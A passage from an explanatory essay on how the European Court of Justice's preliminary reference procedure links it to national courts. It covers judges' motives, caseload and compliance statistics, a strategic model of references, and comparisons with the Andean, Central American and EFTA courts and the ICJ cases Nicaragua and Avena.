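The motives may also have changed over time. Pavone and Kelemen accept that judicial empowerment explains the early decades but argue that it undermined itself. As lower courts challenged higher courts by referring cases to the ECJ, the higher courts had good reason to send references of their own. A supreme court that frames the question can argue for the answer it wants, settle disagreements among the courts below it, and avoid an embarrassing correction prompted by a junior judge. By the early 1990s even the French Council of State saw the advantage. The ECJ, whose caseload was growing, also preferred to deal with a smaller number of authoritative courts.

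Pavone and Kelemen expect this shift to go further in centralised countries such as France, where national institutions control judges' recruitment and promotion, than in Germany, where careers are more local and supreme courts have few ways to discipline judges. A greater role for supreme courts may make the application of EU law more uniform. But if most references come from a few top courts, private parties have fewer ways to reach the ECJ, and a government that gains control of those courts can block much of that access.

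### Reluctant judges and the lawyers who drafted their references

Pavone argues in *The Ghostwriters* that most judges did not want what the ECJ offered, even in the early decades, whereas all these accounts assume that many did. This is a stronger claim than he and Kelemen made in their joint paper. He also argues that lawyers did much of what earlier writers credited to judges. His evidence includes newspaper and court archives, a mapped dataset of thousands of lawsuits and, according to a review in Jotwell, 353 interviews with legal professionals in Italy, Germany and France.

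In *Renouncing Power and Resisting Change*, a chapter of the book, Pavone reports conversations with 134 judges in the three countries. Two of them sat on the Court of Appeal in Bari, in southern Italy. Soon after their promotion, they received a case on which the Italian Court of Cassation and the ECJ had taken conflicting positions. They dismissed the appeal as manifestly inadmissible, a filter they said they almost never used. One of them explained that they would otherwise have had to "write a treatise on EU law". Her colleague, who told most of the story, had at first confused the ECJ with the European Court of Human Rights. According to the empowerment thesis, the two judges should have welcomed the case, because a reference to the ECJ could have produced a ruling that bound their superiors.

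Pavone attributes these judges' behaviour to poor training and heavy workloads, not to laziness or hostility to Europe. The governing council of the Italian judiciary held its first training course on European law in 1993, thirty-six years after the Treaty of Rome. Most law schools in Italy, France and Germany did not add the subject to their curriculum until the 1990s or early 2000s. Judges are supposed to know the law, so a judge who makes a mistake in an unfamiliar field risks her reputation. Many of the judges Pavone met also saw a reference as extra work on top of their backlog, because they had to learn the EU rules and write the question, and the case came back to them afterwards. Burley and Mattli had suggested instead that a reference saves a judge the work of deciding the case.

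Lawyers had more freedom than judges and more to gain. The book's opening chapter, *The Politics of Ghostwriting Lawyers*, describes a small group of pioneers, survivors of the Second World War, who specialised in European law. They looked for clients willing to break a national law that conflicted with it, so that a court would have a case to decide. They then explained to the judge her duty to uphold EU rules and what she stood to gain from doing so, and drafted the reference for her. Because the document that reached Luxembourg bore her name, later readers thought she had initiated it. The French government had not expected this. In 1958 it told the president of the national bar association that the common market could "have nothing to do with lawyers".

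Costa seems to have used much the same method when he left his bill unpaid. He was a lawyer with an interest in the outcome, and he chose a dispute too small to matter for its own sake. Éliane Vogel-Polsky, a Belgian lawyer, used the *Defrenne* cases to campaign for equal treatment of women. Earlier writers knew of such people but usually treated them as exceptions.

Pavone's interviews are better evidence about recent decades than about the 1960s, for which he has to rely on archives and the memories of a few survivors. A judge's complaint about her workload in 2017 does not explain why a Milan magistrate referred a case to Luxembourg in 1964. Lawyers also have a reason to remember their own part as decisive. Even if most judges were reluctant, a few ambitious ones may have been enough, because a single reference could produce a rule for every member state and a determined lawyer could choose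 where to sue. Pavone's findings are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that judges in general sought power than against the claim that some important ones did.

Embedding an international court in national legal systems takes practical support as well as formal powers. A treaty can give every judge the right to refer a question and a duty to apply the answer, but produce very few references if nobody brings suitable cases or helps overworked judges with unfamiliar law. The need for such help also affects who benefits. According to *The Politics of Ghostwriting Lawyers*, corporate law firms gradually displaced the idealistic pioneers, and access to European justice became more unequal.

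Alter argues that litigants who want to change a policy have to follow a court victory with political pressure. Equal opportunity groups in Britain combined litigation with political pressure under a Conservative government that was hostile to European social policy. They won work benefits for part-time employees, got a cap on compensation for discrimination removed, and ended the dismissal of pregnant women from the armed forces.

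### What would have happened without references

Case histories are good for establishing the order of events and can sometimes show what people wanted. They show that the German tax authorities lost to Kloppenburg only after a long fight between courts, and that governments opposed direct effect before the ECJ adopted it. It is therefore hard to claim that the judges were simply carrying out their governments' stated wishes, though such opposition is consistent with Garrett's argument about long-term interests.

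It is much harder to tell from a case history how a dispute would have ended if no national court had been able to apply the ECJ's ruling. Alter is confident that many would have ended in non-compliance. Litigants often went to court after negotiations with officials failed, or after the Commission dropped the matter, settled it, or won a judgment that the government did not act on. She adds that governments avoid some violations because they expect to be sued. If so, case histories miss part of the effect of references, since avoided violations produce no cases.

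*Factortame* shows that governments do not always comply with European rulings because of their own courts. While the companies' case was before the ECJ, the Commission sued the United Kingdom directly over the same Act. In October 1989 the President of the ECJ ordered the government to suspend the nationality requirement for boat owners from other member states. The government changed the law within weeks, about eight months before the ECJ answered the House of Lords. The later order from the Lords dealt with the remaining restrictions, such as those on where owners lived. An account based only on the companies' lawsuit would wrongly credit British courts with the earlier change.

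The well-known histories also almost certainly make national judges look more willing than they were, because they favour cases in which a judge made a reference. *Costa* and *Simmenthal* are famous because the ECJ used such references to announce doctrines. The Bari judges made no reference, and their case would probably be unknown outside the court if they had not described it to Pavone. Nobody knows how many similar cases there were in the 1960s and 1970s.

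The split between the French courts from 1975 to 1989 offers a better test than any single case. The civil and administrative courts worked under the same government, constitution and national commitment to Europe, but only the civil courts would put EU law above a later statute. If enforcement by domestic courts mattered, French officials should have complied with EU law sooner in customs and tax disputes that went to the civil courts than in equally costly disputes before the administrative courts.

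## Statistics and surveys on references, compliance and judges

Keohane and colleagues compare how many cases six international courts and tribunals received per year, on average, from their founding to the late 1990s. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which received the fewest, hears a dispute only if both states agree.

| Court or tribunal | Who can bring a case | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|
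| Permanent Court of Arbitration | Two states together | 0.3 |
| ICJ | One state | 1.7 |
| GATT | One state, often at an industry's request | 4.4 |
| WTO | One state, often at an industry's request | 30.5 |
| European human rights system before the reforms of the 1990s | Individuals, after trying their national courts | 23.9 |
| ECJ | Private parties, through national courts | 100.1 |

Caseloads broadly rise with access, but less neatly than Keohane and colleagues suggest. They put the difference between levels of access at about tenfold or more, yet the WTO, which only states can use, received more cases a year than the old human rights system, which was open to individuals. The averages also cover very different periods. The WTO was only a few years old, while the human rights figure includes decades when some governments had not yet agreed to let individuals complain.

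Comparing two kinds of complainant within one system gives better evidence. Under the old human rights system, governments brought fewer than fifteen complaints against one another, while individuals brought thousands.

These figures measure access more than embeddedness because they count disputes brought to a court. They can mislead even about access. The ICJ had a record nineteen cases on its docket in 1999, but the share of states that let others sue them there without case-by-case consent had fallen from 75 per cent in 1945 to 31 per cent in 1995.

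The average caseload rose about sevenfold from GATT to the WTO, after losing governments gave up their veto, though only states could sue under either system. This isn't clear evidence for embeddedness, because the WTO agreements also covered new subjects, such as services and intellectual property. Embeddedness can still add to a caseload indirectly, because a ruling is worth more to a litigant if a domestic court will enforce it.

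### References to the ECJ since 1961

National courts sent the ECJ one reference in 1961, 141 in 1990 and 641 in 2019, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. The ECJ registered 580 in 2025, about two-thirds of its new cases, which brought the total since 1961 to 14,699. Gaudissart, the court's deputy registrar, adds in his commentary of the same title that another 65 references went to the General Court, making 645 in all, slightly more than in 2019. By comparison, the ECJ received 49 direct actions in 2025 accusing member states of breaching EU law.

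Member states differ widely in how many references their courts send. Italian courts sent 110 in 2025, Polish courts 63, German courts 61 and French courts 17. Gaudissart attributes most of the Italian references to migrants' lawsuits against their removal, in which judges asked when a government may treat a country of origin as safe. Half of the Italian references arrived in February. More than half of the Polish ones concerned unfair contract terms or consumer credit.

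### Trade and the number of references

The political scientists Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell tried to explain such differences with a dataset of nearly 3,000 references from 1961 to the mid-1990s. They argued that people who do business across borders come into conflict with national rules and go to court to have European rules applied. Data on investment and other cross-border activity were incomplete, so they used trade between member states as a proxy for all of it.

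Across the twelve member states of the time, average yearly trade with the other members accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the average number of references. A second model, using trade and a marker for the years after 1969, accounted for 91 per cent of the year-to-year variation in total references from the whole Community. By then the ECJ had announced direct effect and primacy, and the treaty's deadline for removing trade barriers had passed.

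These high correlations should be read cautiously, because any two series that rise for thirty years will correlate, and large economies have more lawsuits as well as more trade. Stone Sweet and Brunell adjusted for the shared upward trend and reported that trade predicted references better than population or national income did, but twelve countries are too few to separate such closely related measures with much confidence. Krehbiel and Cheruvu (2020), in *Can International Courts Enhance Domestic Judicial Review?*, also object that country-level explanations can show why one state's courts refer more often than another's, but not why a judge refers one case and decides the next one herself.

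Trade also explains the recent number and subjects of references poorly. Between 2021 and 2025 Bulgarian courts sent 232 references and French courts 107, although France has a far larger economy. In the early 1970s more than half of all references concerned agriculture or the free movement of goods. In 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, ten of 580 references concerned these two fields, while 134 concerned asylum, criminal justice and related matters. Trade may well have produced the lawsuits behind the ECJ's early case law, but many litigants now have other reasons to use EU law.

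The dataset also offers some evidence on whether national courts were doing what their governments wanted. British judges referred far more cases a year on equal treatment of men and women than judges in any other member state, while Conservative governments were blocking new European laws on the subject. The government did not want these cases, though Garrett could reply that Britain gained from the system as a whole. The number was probably high because women in Britain had better-organised support for their lawsuits, from trade unions and the Equal Opportunities Commission, a public body, and not because British employers discriminated more than others.

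### What happens after the ECJ answers

Nyikos (2003), in *The Preliminary Reference Process*, expects national courts to overwhelmingly apply the ECJ's rulings. A party who can see that she is going to lose may therefore carry out the ruling voluntarily, so that the national court never has to decide the case. Nyikos calls this desistment and describes it as common but often overlooked.

Desistment, where the losing party gives way before the national court rules, makes it hard to say how often referring courts apply the ECJ's answers. In an invented example, the ECJ answers 100 references, the losing party gives way in 30, and national courts follow the ECJ in 65 of the remaining 70. The implementation rate is 65 per cent if only national judgments count as implementation, 93 per cent if the settled cases are left out, and 95 per cent if they count as successes. The litigants in this example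 settle because they expect judges to follow the ECJ, so 65 per cent would badly understate the effect of the link to national courts.

The ECJ also closes some references without answering them. The Court of Justice of the European Union reports that the ECJ completed 458 reference proceedings in 2025, counting joined cases as one. In 76 of them, the ECJ removed the case from its register, declared that it did not need to decide, or passed the case to the General Court.

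Even if every referring court followed the ruling it received, governments might not apply that ruling to other people in the same position. A health ministry, for example, may keep refusing refunds to other patients after a judge awards one. *The National Judiciary—Sword of European Court of Justice Rulings* examines the dispute over the *Kohll* and *Decker* rulings of 1998, which allowed patients to claim back the cost of some treatment and medical goods bought in another member state. France, Germany and the United Kingdom resisted. National courts then repeatedly issued decisions that contradicted domestic legislation, until legislators acted to end the legal uncertainty. The link to national courts worked in all three countries, but it took many lawsuits, and a measure based on the first referring court would have missed most of the process.

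Most cases involving EU law never reach the ECJ, so it also matters how national judges treat its case law when they make no reference. In principle they must all follow the ECJ's earlier rulings, but Pivoda (2022) finds that in routine cases they vary greatly in how they apply and engage with them. A judge who has waited more than a year for an answer from the ECJ has an obvious reason to use it, while other judges may not know that the ruling exists.

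### Selection bias in compliance rates

Compliance rates depend heavily on which disputes reach a court. Suppose a government breaks EU law in 100 disputes. In 80 of them it cares little about the rule and would obey 95 per cent of adverse rulings. In the other 20 it cares a great deal and would obey only 40 per cent. If all 100 disputes reached the ECJ, the government would obey 76 of the first 80 rulings and 8 of the other 20, a compliance rate of 84 per cent.

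Now suppose that national judges refer all the easy cases but only 5 of the hard ones. The government obeys 76 rulings in the easy cases and 2 in the hard ones, so the compliance rate rises to 92 per cent. If an interstate tribunal received only the 20 hard cases, because governments rarely sue one another over small matters, its rate would be 40 per cent. The ECJ would look more than twice as effective as the tribunal, even though the government responded to both in the same way.

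The same bias may explain part of the difference Helfer and Slaughter report between references and direct suits against member states. To find out, researchers need data on how much each government stood to lose and on the disputes that judges chose not to refer.

### References as a way to strengthen a national court

Krehbiel and Cheruvu collected data of this kind to test an argument that reverses the usual account of the link. National courts also depend on governments to carry out their judgments, so a judge who expects her government to ignore her may refer a case to get the ECJ's backing for her ruling. Tridimas and Tridimas (2004) had already applied rational-choice theory to the preliminary reference, treating litigants and national courts as demanding rulings that the ECJ supplies. Krehbiel and Cheruvu add the risk that the government will not comply.

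Their model has two players, a national court that wants to apply EU law and a government that wants to keep its policy. The court decides whether to refer the case and then whether to rule against the government. If the court rules against it, the government decides whether to obey.

The policy is worth α to the government. Defiance costs it β in political damage if the national court acted alone, and κ if the court first referred the case. The government defies a ruling whenever α exceeds the cost. The court gains λ if the government obeys, suffers a loss if the government defies it, and pays ε for making a reference, mainly in time. An Italian judge whom Krehbiel and Cheruvu quote from Pavone's interviews said that a reference "is like writing ten judgments". Leaving aside ties, the court's best choice depends on where α lies:

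- **α is below both β and κ.** The government would obey the national court in any case, so the court rules against it without a reference.
- **α is above both β and κ.** The government would defy the ruling even after a reference, so the court avoids the conflict and rules in the government's favour.
- **α lies between β and a higher κ.** Only a reference would make the government obey. The court refers the case if λ is greater than ε, and otherwise rules in the government's favour.
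- **α lies between κ and a higher β.** A reference would make defiance cheaper, so the court rules against the government on its own.

For example, suppose a policy is worth 5 to the government, which would lose 3 by defying the national court and 8 by defying it after a reference. The government would ignore a judgment that the national court gave alone but obey the same judgment after a reference. If the court gains 4 from obedience and loses 1 by making a reference, it refers the case.

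In this model, the government complies with every ruling against it, however weak the national courts are, because a judge who foresees defiance either makes a reference or gives in. Weak courts rule against the government less often than strong ones, and a compliance rate does not measure that difference. In practice, some defiance occurs because judges sometimes misjudge their governments.

Krehbiel and Cheruvu illustrate the argument with three references from the Polish Supreme Court in 2018. The government had created a disciplinary chamber within that court, and the president would choose its members on the advice of a council selected by parliament. The government had already refused to comply with earlier Supreme Court decisions. In its answer, the ECJ stressed that the Supreme Court had authority to decide whether the new bodies were lawful, and the government publicly repeated its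 commitment to abide by the ECJ's decisions. That commitment is much weaker evidence than a change in the disciplinary chamber would have been.

For a wider test, the researchers used a database of national decisions involving EU law, which an association of supreme administrative courts compiles with help from the ECJ's research service. They selected 689 cases from 1998 and 1999 in six policy areas, including agriculture, taxation and consumer rights. National courts had referred 204 of them, or 30 per cent, to the ECJ. To estimate how much a government would risk by defying a pro-EU ruling, the researchers used opinion polls that asked whether national governments or the EU should make decisions in each area. The risk is lower where voters want decisions made at home.

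Courts were more likely to refer a case when this measure suggested a greater risk of defiance. The pattern appeared only in member states where the public had high trust in the ECJ, which fits the model, since a distrusted court can lend little support. It was stronger for lower courts than for high courts.

The 30 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of EU-law cases that judges normally refer. The database draws partly on national decisions that follow a reference, so it probably captures referred cases more fully than others, and the criteria for including cases may have differed between countries and years. The polls are only an indirect guide to what a government would do. Judges might also refer more cases in areas where voters resist EU decision-making because the law there is less settled, whatever they expect ministers to do. The results are consistent with strategic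 references but do not establish the judges' motives.

The ECJ could also behave strategically by avoiding rulings that governments would defy, which would raise compliance without making the court more powerful. Krehbiel and Cheruvu leave this possibility out of their model, while Tridimas and Tridimas examine how much discretion the court has when it answers a national court. There is little direct evidence that governments influence the ECJ's decisions through appointments. Keohane and colleagues report a widespread rumour that Germany chose a less activist judge in the 1980s to restrain the court, but say hard evidence is almost impossible to find. Federico Mancini, an ECJ judge who had long doubted that governments could politicise the court in this way, remarked in the 1990s that those who favoured stronger European authority now had a majority of only eight to seven.

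### Public support for rulings from national courts

Cheruvu and Krehbiel (2024) point out in *Do Preliminary References Increase Public Support for European Law?* that national courts, like the ECJ, cannot enforce their rulings against a determined government. Many explanations of the ECJ's success assume that governments cannot disobey their own courts, an assumption that therefore needs explaining. Cheruvu and Krehbiel suggest that a national court helps through its standing with the public, because voters who accept a ruling are less likely to reward a government for resisting it.

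The British case *Drake* shows how this might work. A woman who had left work to care for a disabled person won her claim to a state benefit after a reference to the ECJ. The Equal Opportunities Commission then ran a media campaign with local meetings, which made it embarrassing for a government that presented itself as pro-family to keep denying the benefit to women.

To test the idea, Cheruvu and Krehbiel ran an experiment in a nationally representative survey of 1,205 Germans in September 2021. All respondents read about an imaginary law that kept unvaccinated citizens of other EU countries out of Germany. One group, chosen at random, read that the ECJ had ruled that the law breached EU rules on free movement. The other group read that the German Federal Constitutional Court had asked the ECJ for its opinion and then ruled against the law on that basis. In both versions, Germany had to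 let the travellers in.

Respondents then said whether they agreed with the decision, whether they accepted it as final, and whether they would support the government if it refused to comply. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 1. Support for the ruling was nearly one-fifth of a standard deviation higher when it came from the German court, a small effect. The whole effect came from people who had more confidence in the German court than in the ECJ. In this group, average support was 0.39 for the ECJ's ruling and 0.51 for the German court's, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Among everyone else, the German court's involvement made no statistically detectable difference.

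The experiment bears directly on embeddedness because the legal outcome was the same in both versions. However, readers of the second version learned that two courts had reached the same conclusion, while the others read about only one. Some of the difference may come from the two courts agreeing, not from one of them being German.

The choice of court also favoured a positive result. The Federal Constitutional Court has unusually high public support, and it rarely makes references like the one in the story. The Court of Justice of the European Union records only two from it since Germany's first reference in 1965. Cheruvu and Krehbiel acknowledge this and report very similar results from a second experiment on the taxation of foreign pensions, which used the Federal Court of Justice and a local tax court. Both experiments took place in Germany, and both told respondents about the ruling,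 which many people would never hear of outside a survey.

Researchers disagree about how much the public cares about the source of a ruling. Madsen and colleagues, whom Cheruvu and Krehbiel quote, link this question to popular backlash against international institutions. If people object mainly to what a ruling requires, they will oppose it almost as much when a national court delivers it. The German experiment suggests that the source matters to some people, though citizens may care more about the outcome.

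Trust in courts also varies between countries. In a 2018 survey across the EU, 53 per cent of respondents trusted their national legal system and 48 per cent trusted the ECJ. National courts were trusted more in fourteen of the twenty-eight member states, and the ECJ in thirteen, ten of which had joined in 2004 or later. In those thirteen states, a national court's involvement may add little public support for an ECJ ruling and could even make it less popular. The strategic judges in the earlier study would have more to gain there, because they would be drawing on the public's greater trust in the ECJ.

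## Comparisons with courts and tribunals outside the EU

Governments outside the EU have copied the preliminary reference without forming a political union. The Andean Tribunal of Justice in Quito has much the same powers as the ECJ, but the national courts it works with are weaker. The Central American Court of Justice in Managua also has broad powers, but national judges can choose whether to consult it. The EFTA Court in Luxembourg works with strong national courts, though its answers do not formally bind them.

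### The Andean Tribunal of Justice

The Andean Community is a trade bloc of Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru. Venezuela was also a member until 2006. In 1979 the members agreed to create a tribunal modelled on the ECJ, with preliminary references and a procedure for suing governments that break Andean law. The Tribunal adopted direct effect and primacy in its earliest rulings, citing ECJ judgments. Helfer, Alter and Guerzovich (2009), in *Islands of Effective International Adjudication*, treat the Tribunal as a natural experiment because it has the same design as the European court but operates in very different conditions. The Andean countries had unstable governments and courts with little independence, and traded mostly with countries outside the bloc.

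National courts sent the Andean Tribunal only 32 references in its first decade. The number then rose sharply, and by the end of 2007 the Tribunal had given 1,338 preliminary rulings. Of these, 1,303 (97 per cent) concerned intellectual property, mostly trademarks, although Andean law also covers customs, taxes, competition and insurance. *La consulta prejudicial en la Corte Centroamericana de Justicia* (Esquivel Avendaño, 2023) gives a total of 3,460 references from 1985 to 2015, or about 115 a year.

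Most of the Tribunal's cases concerned intellectual property, which Helfer and colleagues attribute to the domestic agencies that register trademarks and patents. The Tribunal's judges and procedure were the same for customs duties, so they cannot explain the difference. Governments created or rebuilt the trademark and patent agencies in the 1990s, when international lenders were pressing them to open their markets. The lenders also paid for training and equipment. Indecopi, the Peruvian agency, got most of its money from fees and fines, which gave it some protection from ministers.

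When an agency refused a firm's trademark or registered a rival's, the firm could appeal to a national court, which asked the Tribunal what the Andean rules meant. Challenges to agency decisions on trademarks, patents and similar rights produced 1,285 of the 1,338 rulings. Agency officials in Lima and Bogotá told the researchers that they read new rulings as soon as they came out and used them to decide other applications, so a ruling in one lawsuit could change many decisions that never reached a court. The Tribunal also required agencies to hear competitors' objections and give written reasons, which made it harder to decide an application by bribery or political favour.

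National judges were less enthusiastic, and the highest courts at first ignored their duty to refer cases, partly because they feared losing sovereignty. Trademark lawyers lobbied the judges and, when that failed, complained to the General Secretariat, the Community's executive body. Peru's Supreme Court began to refer cases only in 2005, after the Secretariat had twice found Peru in breach. Colombia sent nearly two-thirds of all references, while Bolivian and Venezuelan courts sent three between them. Colombia's Council of State hears trademark appeals. Its members serve a single eight-year term, do not compete for promotion and told the researchers that they had little interest in guarding judicial power. This evidence is closer to Pavone's account of reluctant judges and persistent lawyers than to the theory that judges refer cases to gain power.

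### Disputes over medicines and tariffs

Because trademark cases rarely matter much to a government, Helfer and colleagues also examine disputes over medicines, in which the United States and American drug companies pressed Andean governments to give more protection than Andean law allowed.

In 1993 Ecuador signed an agreement with the United States to patent medicines already patented abroad. Andean law did not allow this because the medicines were no longer new. The president put the agreement into effect by decree, and the Ecuadorian agency granted 23 such patents. Local makers of generic drugs sued, and a national court referred the case to the Tribunal. The Tribunal ruled in the drug makers' favour, but the national court upheld the decree anyway. The General Secretariat then sued Ecuador before the Tribunal and won in 1996. This direct suit brought the compliance that the reference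 had not. Within weeks the government revoked the decree, and the agency went on to reject at least 120 pending applications, though the researchers could not confirm that it had cancelled all of the original 23 patents.

In Peru a ruling took effect with less help from the government. The patent agency, Indecopi, had refused to patent Viagra because Pfizer had discovered only a new use for a known substance. President Alberto Fujimori then issued a decree allowing such patents, and Indecopi granted one in 1999. Local drug makers complained, and in 2001 the Tribunal ruled against Peru. Indecopi cancelled the patent within months, although the government never repealed the decree. An agency official explained that once the Tribunal had interpreted the law, "our own interpretation is void". But the government did not press Indecopi to keep the patent. Since the agency had given way to the president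 before, it is unclear whether it would have cancelled the patent under pressure.

Helfer and colleagues note that Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Uruguay gave in to American pressure to patent older medicines at about the same time. This suggests that the Andean system made a difference. However, those countries were not bound by the Andean ban either, so the comparison cannot separate the Tribunal's effect from that of the rule itself.

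The Tribunal had less success where the agencies were not involved. In 2005 it ruled against a Colombian decree that gave drug companies exclusive rights to their test data for up to five years. Health ministries handled this subject, and they had no previous relationship with the Tribunal. Colombia undid the ruling legally rather than defying it, by persuading Ecuador and Peru to adopt an official interpretation of Andean law that allowed the decree. Bolivia and Venezuela could not vote on the interpretation because they had not paid their membership dues.

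Helfer and colleagues give three reasons why references did not spread to other subjects. Andean rules on those subjects contain more loopholes, the Tribunal interprets them narrowly, and no group has a professional interest in enforcing them. They think the third may be the most important, but it is hard to separate from the first, since even a committed agency can do little with a rule full of loopholes. In their later book *Transplanting International Courts*, Alter and Helfer still find the Tribunal effective only in intellectual property. According to Opinio Juris' *Introduction to Symposium on Transplanting International Courts* (2018), the book also argues that the ECJ benefited from organised groups of lawyers who campaigned for European law, which the Andes mostly lack. Trademark lawyers' paying clients had no particular reason to care about a common market.

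A 2026 tariff dispute shows how Andean law works without an agency or a court to apply it. Mondaq's *La Comunidad Andina Y Su Vigencia Jurídica* gives the chronology. From January Ecuador charged Colombian goods a customs fee that rose from 30 to 100 per cent, and Colombia retaliated. On 7 May the General Secretariat ordered both countries to remove their measures within ten working days. Ecuador missed the deadline and challenged the orders, but its repeal of the fee took effect on 1 June. Colombia then repealed its 30 per cent tariffs, and both countries had followed the Andean order, according to Trujillo Velásquez (2026) in *Ministerio de Comercio derogó aranceles de 30% a productos del Ecuador*.

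The timing fits that explanation, but a political deal could also explain the fee's removal. Briceño (2026) reports in *Ecuador recaudó $149,4 millones con la "tasa de seguridad" a Colombia* that Ecuador's president dropped the fee, which had raised $149.4 million in four months, after a deal with Abelardo de la Espriella, a candidate for the Colombian presidency. The Andean Community rejected Ecuador's challenges only in late June, after the fee had ended (Briceño, 2026, *CAN ratifica que Ecuador violó el Acuerdo de Cartagena*). The two governments ended up doing what the order required, but this sequence doesn't show how much the order contributed.

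### The Central American Court of Justice

The Central American Court began work in 1994. States, regional institutions, national judges and private parties can all bring matters before it, and its answers to references are binding. It has also declared that Central American law has direct effect and takes priority over national law, including constitutions. In theory, it should therefore be highly effective.

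Between 1994 and 2021, however, it answered only 13 references, according to Esquivel Avendaño. Courts in El Salvador sent 11 of them, including five from one judge who asked the same question about different defendants in a customs matter. Guatemala and Nicaragua sent one each. Delay probably doesn't explain the low number, since the court took between one and nine months to answer.

Esquivel Avendaño blames the low number mainly on the court's statute, which does not require any judge to refer. The Andean experience partly supports her. Colombia's Council of State decides trademark appeals in first and last instance, so it must refer them, and a party can challenge an Andean judgment given without a compulsory reference. But Peru's Supreme Court made no references for two decades despite its duty to refer, and lower courts in the EU have sent a great many references they had no duty to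 make. She also suggests that Central American judges may not know about the procedure, though she did not test this.

The subject of the dispute does not by itself explain the low number of Central American references either. The first, from a civil court in San Salvador in 2005, concerned the misuse of a trademark. Such cases multiplied in the Andes once agencies and specialised lawyers were handling them routinely, but no steady flow followed in Central America. The highest courts of Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala have also openly resisted Central American law by holding that their constitutions rank above it.

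### The EFTA Court

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are outside the EU but take part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, in force since 1994. Their courts can send questions about EEA law to the Court of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA Court). Much of the law is the same as in the EU, and all three countries have independent courts, but the formal link between those courts and the EFTA Court is weaker than in the EU. The EFTA Court gives advisory opinions, the agreement does not expressly require even the highest national courts to ask for one, and EEA law does not have direct effect and primacy in the form the ECJ developed.

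National courts nevertheless appear to follow these opinions nearly always. A Norwegian case shows the strength and limits of this practice. Veronika Finanger was badly injured while riding in a car with a drunk driver. A Norwegian statute denied compensation to passengers who knew that the driver was drunk, and in 1999 the EFTA Court advised that this was contrary to EEA law. Norway's Supreme Court accepted that interpretation in 2000, but a majority still applied the statute because its wording was clear. In the EU, primacy would have required the court to set the statute aside if the conflicting EU rule had direct effect. Finanger then brought a second lawsuit, against the state for failing to change its law, and in 2005 the Supreme Court held the state liable.

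Norwegian judges have occasionally openly disagreed with the EFTA Court, as the Supreme Court did in 2013 over parts of an opinion on shipyard workers' pay. A more serious weakness is that judges might not ask for an opinion at all. For years the Norwegian welfare administration wrongly treated people who took certain benefits to other EEA countries as having broken the rules, and courts convicted dozens of them of fraud. The Supreme Court asked for an opinion on the practice only after the authorities admitted the error in 2019, and it acquitted the defendant after receiving the answer.

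| Court | Must the highest national courts refer? | Is the answer binding? | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECJ | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | 14,699 from 1961 to 2025 |
| Andean Tribunal | Yes | Yes | 3,460 from 1985 to 2015 |
| Central American Court | Not stated | Yes | 13 from 1994 to 2021 |
| EFTA Court | Not expressly | No | Usually fewer than 20 a year |

Whether an answer is binding is a poor predictor of whether judges use the procedure. Three small countries send the EFTA Court more questions in a few years than Central American judges sent their court in twenty-seven, although only the Central American answers are binding. The EFTA Court also somewhat weakens Posner and Yoo's argument, because Norwegian voters twice rejected EU membership and Norwegian courts still follow its opinions. It does not refute the argument, because Norway is culturally close to the EU and depends on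 access to its market, so its government has good reason to want EEA law to work.

### Nicaragua v United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua sued at the ICJ in 1984. After the ICJ decided it could hear the case, the United States stopped taking part. In June 1986 the court held that the United States had used force unlawfully and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs. It ordered the United States to stop and to pay compensation, in an amount to be settled later.

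Under the United Nations Charter, a state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, but the United States vetoed the resolution in October 1986. The General Assembly then called for compliance, but it cannot enforce the judgment.

Some American citizens living in Nicaragua asked a US federal court to stop the funding of the contras because it violated the ICJ's judgment. In *Committee of United States Citizens Living in Nicaragua v Reagan* (1988), an appeals court in Washington held that private parties could not enforce the judgment, and that in American law a later act of Congress prevails over an earlier treaty. Costa's dispute over his electricity bill had raised the same conflict between a treaty and a later statute, and there the ECJ had held that the treaty prevails.

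Congress ended military aid to the contras in 1988, mainly for reasons other than the ICJ's ruling. In 1990 the Sandinistas lost an election to Violeta Chamorro, whose government needed American aid. In September 1991, before the ICJ had set any compensation, Nicaragua told the court it was dropping the case. Because the claim belonged to the state, a new government could abandon it on behalf of everyone who had suffered losses.

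The outcome of *Nicaragua* is what Keohane and colleagues expect from an interstate tribunal when one state depends on the other. But comparing it with *Cassis de Dijon* reveals little about what a link to domestic courts would have achieved, because the main difference between the cases is that one concerned a war and the other a dispute over liqueur. Judges in most countries are reluctant to interfere in armed conflict, and a government fighting a war by proxy will probably resist an order from its own courts as well.

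### Avena and Medellín

*Avena* is a better test of the domestic link, because the judgment concerned ordinary criminal cases and the American president wanted to comply with it. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, police who arrest a foreigner must tell her without delay that she can contact her consulate. Mexico sued the United States over Mexicans on death row who had not been told this. In March 2004 the ICJ found a breach in 51 cases and ordered the United States to review and reconsider the convictions and sentences, but let it choose how to do so.

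One of the 51 was José Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder. In 2005 President George W. Bush instructed state courts to give effect to the judgment, but his administration also withdrew from the agreement that had allowed Mexico to sue. The Texas courts refused to reconsider Medellín's case because he had raised the consular issue too late under state law. He took the case to the US Supreme Court.

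In *Medellín v Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the ICJ's judgment, though binding on the United States under international law, was not directly enforceable as domestic law. Article 94 of the United Nations Charter obliges each member to "undertake to comply" with ICJ decisions. The majority read this as a promise of future action by the political branches, not an instruction to judges. It added that the president could not turn the judgment into domestic law on his own, because that required a statute from Congress. The dissenting judges thought the treaties already made the judgment enforceable in court.

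Congress did not pass such a statute, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008 despite a further ICJ order not to. Domestic enforcement usually matters because a government does not want to comply. Here the president wanted to comply, but the judgment was still not carried out because neither he nor the ICJ could bind the Texas courts.

Oklahoma treated another of the 51 differently. In May 2004 its highest criminal court halted the execution of Osbaldo Torres and ordered a hearing on whether the missing consular help had harmed his defence. On the same day the governor reduced his sentence to life imprisonment, citing the ICJ's judgment among his reasons. Torres and Medellín relied on the same judgment under the same federal constitution, so the difference came from the officials and judges of the two states, although the facts of their crimes also differed and the governor could show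 mercy for any reason. The two cases suggest that a link to domestic courts depends on the views of particular judges when the law leaves the choice to them.

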